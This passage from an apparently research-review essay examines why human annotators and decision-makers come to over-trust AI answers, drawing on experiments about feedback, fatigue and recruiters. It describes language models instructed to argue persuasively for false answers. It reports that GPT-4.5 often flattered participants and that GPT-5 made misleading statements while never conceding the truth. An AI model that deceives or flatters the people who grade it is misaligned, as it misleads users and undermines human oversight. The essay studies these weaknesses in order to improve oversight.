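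Annotators who read thousands of rationales might learn which ones tend to fail. For example, they might notice that a model often cites real laws but misstates their contents, and start to look up every law it cites. Or, after a long run of answers that seem correct, they might decide that checking is a waste of time. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the wrong ones that came later.

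Annotators need feedback to learn which rationales fail, because an accepted error that nobody corrects looks to them like a correct answer and counts as evidence that the model is reliable. If a share p of the answers is wrong and annotators catch a share q of those errors, then:

Apparent error rate = p × q

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and annotators catch 40% of its errors, it will seem to them to be wrong only 4% of the time. If they respond by checking less, they will catch fewer errors and the model will seem even more reliable.

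Annotators often don't get this feedback, because developers may ask for grades when they don't know which answers are right themselves. An employer can include some questions with known answers, but this helps annotators learn only if they see their results. Telling annotators how often they agree with their colleagues is easier, but if most colleagues favour long rationales, it could teach them to do the same.

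### An assistant that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In the first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

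The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth and last, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

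| Experiment | Participants | Form of advice | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Conversation with AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | Conversation with AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 students in total | Conversation with AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | | Conversation with AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | | AI's answer only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
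| 3 | | AI's answer only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | 263 people on Prolific in total | Conversation with AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | | Conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an AI adviser with a good record more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. Experiment 3 provides the best evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and the last piece of advice was always wrong. That advice was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Even so, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of participants out of the right answer when they received no feedback.

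In experiment 1, participants' trust changed quickly. In conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, agreement with the helpful adviser rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. It fell from 77% to 54% with the mixed adviser and from 56% to 35% with the unhelpful one. In experiment 2, which gave no feedback, there was no clear trend with any adviser.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. In the first conversation of experiment 4, participants sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements, but with a human adviser in only 50%. The AI was usually arguing for the right answer in those cases. Once the AI had a good record, participants sided with it in 90% of disagreements, a small increase that could be due to chance.

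Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In experiment 1, the last question was one that participants had answered with little confidence. After four pieces of wrong advice, they still followed the unhelpful adviser 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, they accepted 81% of the right answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the wrong ones. But those who had been given only false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than those who had been given only true ones. Annotators might likewise reject several bad answers from a model without checking the rest more carefully.

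### Acceptance, persuasion and knowledge

Experiment 3 also had a condition close to answer-only, in which participants saw just a message that named the answer as correct, with no reasons. Overall, participants adopted the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after the bare message. The difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of explanations, because a conversation can persuade in ways that a written rationale can't.

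Feedback reduced acceptance of the unhelpful adviser's wrong answers in both forms, but it is less clear that feedback made participants harder to persuade. The conversation raised acceptance from 6% to 21% with feedback and from 16% to 48% without it. The rise with feedback was much smaller in percentage points, but the odds of acceptance increased about fourfold with feedback and about fivefold without it. These ratios are very uncertain because 6% represents only about three people.

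Having studied the subject didn't seem to protect participants from being persuaded. Those who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability higher answered more of the initial questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade in physics or logic, and slightly easier to persuade in probability. This is weak evidence about experts, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced" and most participants were psychology undergraduates.

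Participants were harder to mislead when they were more confident in a correct answer. The researchers' statistical model predicts that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence in a particular answer is closer to relative expertise than a general rating of physics knowledge is. But it was a poor guide to what participants knew, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

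People who enjoy effortful thinking were also harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may protect people more than expertise does. However, the study was a somewhat weak test of expertise, because it relied on a few self-ratings and included few experts.

The researchers had also told the AI to be persuasive, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake might produce less forceful arguments for it, and a paid grader might take more care.

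### Fifty tasks in a row

People can become more accepting of AI answers within half an hour. Zhang, Tong and colleagues investigated this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* because they suspected that long, tiring series of tasks partly caused the overreliance found in many experiments. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options while seeing an AI's prediction. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction. The paper doesn't mention any feedback after each task.

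The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, in random order, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, so that they could measure overreliance as the session went on. The next table shows the start and end of their fitted trend lines for participants who did all the tasks in one session without highlighting. The acceptance rate for right predictions, d′, and c are calculated from the paper's figures.

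| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 47% | 60% |
| Right predictions accepted | 78% | 88% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Seconds per task | 24 | 10 |

By the end, participants worked more than twice as fast and accepted more predictions, whether right or wrong. Their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones hardly changed. One would expect this if practice made checking seem unnecessary, but participants may also have come to trust the AI for other reasons, or become bored.

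To separate fatigue from growing trust, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do five tasks at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. The breaks didn't reduce overreliance. In the trend analysis, overreliance was about 11 points higher in this group, though a comparison of participants' averages found no significant difference. Some participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have annoyed people more than they refreshed them.

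Highlighting may have affected the group with breaks, where overreliance rose over time among people who saw the highlights and fell slightly among those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers advise caution because each of the four groups had only about 12 people. Like the heatmap results, this result might not apply to written rationales.

Seeing AI answers may also reduce the effort people put into their own. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 1,364 people on Prolific, who answered ten yes-or-no questions and could then revise each answer. One group revised without help, another first saw a language model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence.

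The group that saw both gave their own first answers faster than the other groups across all ten rounds (p < 0.001), but there was no detectable difference in the first round alone (p = 0.425). Sun and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure gradually speeds people up. However, they compare only the first round with all ten rounds together, so the speed-up may not have been gradual.

The change affected the participants' own thinking, before they saw the model's answer to that question. People who expect help may put less effort into a first attempt. In the group with help, first answers were right 62.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment showed no rationales, so its results can't show whether explanations would have made people even faster. The result suggests that having graders form their own answer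 before reading the AI's could become a weaker safeguard with practice.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the experiment Dell'Acqua reports in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, professional recruiters received a little feedback but worked for a longer period without any. They used application details to judge whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview. The right answers came from the candidates' scores on an international skills test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

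They judged four applications alone and eight with AI recommendations, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was. The results for those last 32 applications were:

| AI assistance | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 72.3% |
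| 75% accurate | 30 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 19 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Nearly perfect | 19 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one, but there is much less evidence that they made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), although the difference was borderline significant on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. He expects the result for time to hold up better than the result for accuracy.

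The recruiters probably didn't learn the difference between the two systems from feedback. In eight applications, an AI that is 85% accurate makes 1.2 mistakes on average, and one that is 75% accurate makes 2. That difference is too small to notice reliably, so most of the effect probably came from the instructions. As Collins notes, the instructions differed in more than the percentage. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and either phrase could have affected how carefully recruiters worked.

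Recruiters with the weaker AI showed little sign of improvement over the 32 applications without feedback, although Dell'Acqua writes that they learned to work with it and improved. Their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. The extra time they spent on each application fell from about 12 seconds to 8, which may mean they became more efficient or less vigilant.

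Experience didn't clearly help either. The weaker AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the others, but that gap could be due to chance. The results include no separate figure for how often recruiters accepted wrong recommendations. None of the recommendations came with a rationale, so it is unclear whether one would have kept recruiters alert or made them more complacent.

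### A working year

These experiments were far shorter than an annotator's job. The recruiters worked for about an hour, and Zhang and colleagues' participants each judged 50 items. An annotator who works 29 hours a week, the maximum for the Google search raters described earlier, would work about 1,400 hours in a 48-week year. At two minutes an item, the annotator would judge about 42,000 items, more than 800 times as many as each of those participants.

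Extending the trends from these experiments over a whole year would be a mistake. Overreliance that rises by 13 points in 50 tasks can't keep rising at that rate. Annotators might also discover things that take hundreds of examples to notice, or lose interest in ways that don't show up in an hour.

### When the model is replaced

Annotators who receive feedback might learn about one particular model, such as how often it is wrong or which subjects it handles badly. They might also learn about rationales in general, such as that a rationale's length is little evidence that the answer is correct, or that a true detail may fit a different answer equally well.

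Jones and colleagues' participants seem to have learned mainly how reliable the adviser was. Its record affected how often they followed its advice even when it gave only an answer, with no reasoning to learn from. Someone who knows that an adviser is always wrong can reject its advice without reading the argument. That knowledge doesn't help them judge a new adviser's arguments, and the researchers didn't test whether participants would distrust a new adviser too.

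What annotators have learned about a model can mislead them when developers replace it. If the new model is more accurate, they may reject too many correct answers, and if it makes different mistakes, they may check the wrong things. They might also give the new model the high initial trust that Jones and colleagues observed.

The signs of a bad argument can also change from one model to another. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, so Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 in the fourth. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered participants in 40% of conversations, compared with 8% for GPT-5. When it had to defend a false answer, GPT-4.5 admitted the truth in 4.6% of conversations, but GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also made more misleading statements in defence of false answers. People who had learned to distrust flattery, or to press the model until it backed down,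 would have found those habits much less useful with GPT-5.

Learning about one model can also take longer than the model stays in use. Suppose that half of a model's rationales cite a source and half don't, and that answers are wrong 20% of the time in one group and 10% in the other. By the usual statistical standards, an annotator would need feedback on about 200 answers of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If the employer gives feedback on 5% of items, the annotator would have to grade 8,000 items, which would take about nine weeks at the pace above. General lessons about rationales would still apply to a new model, but annotators also need feedback to learn those, preferably on answers from several models.
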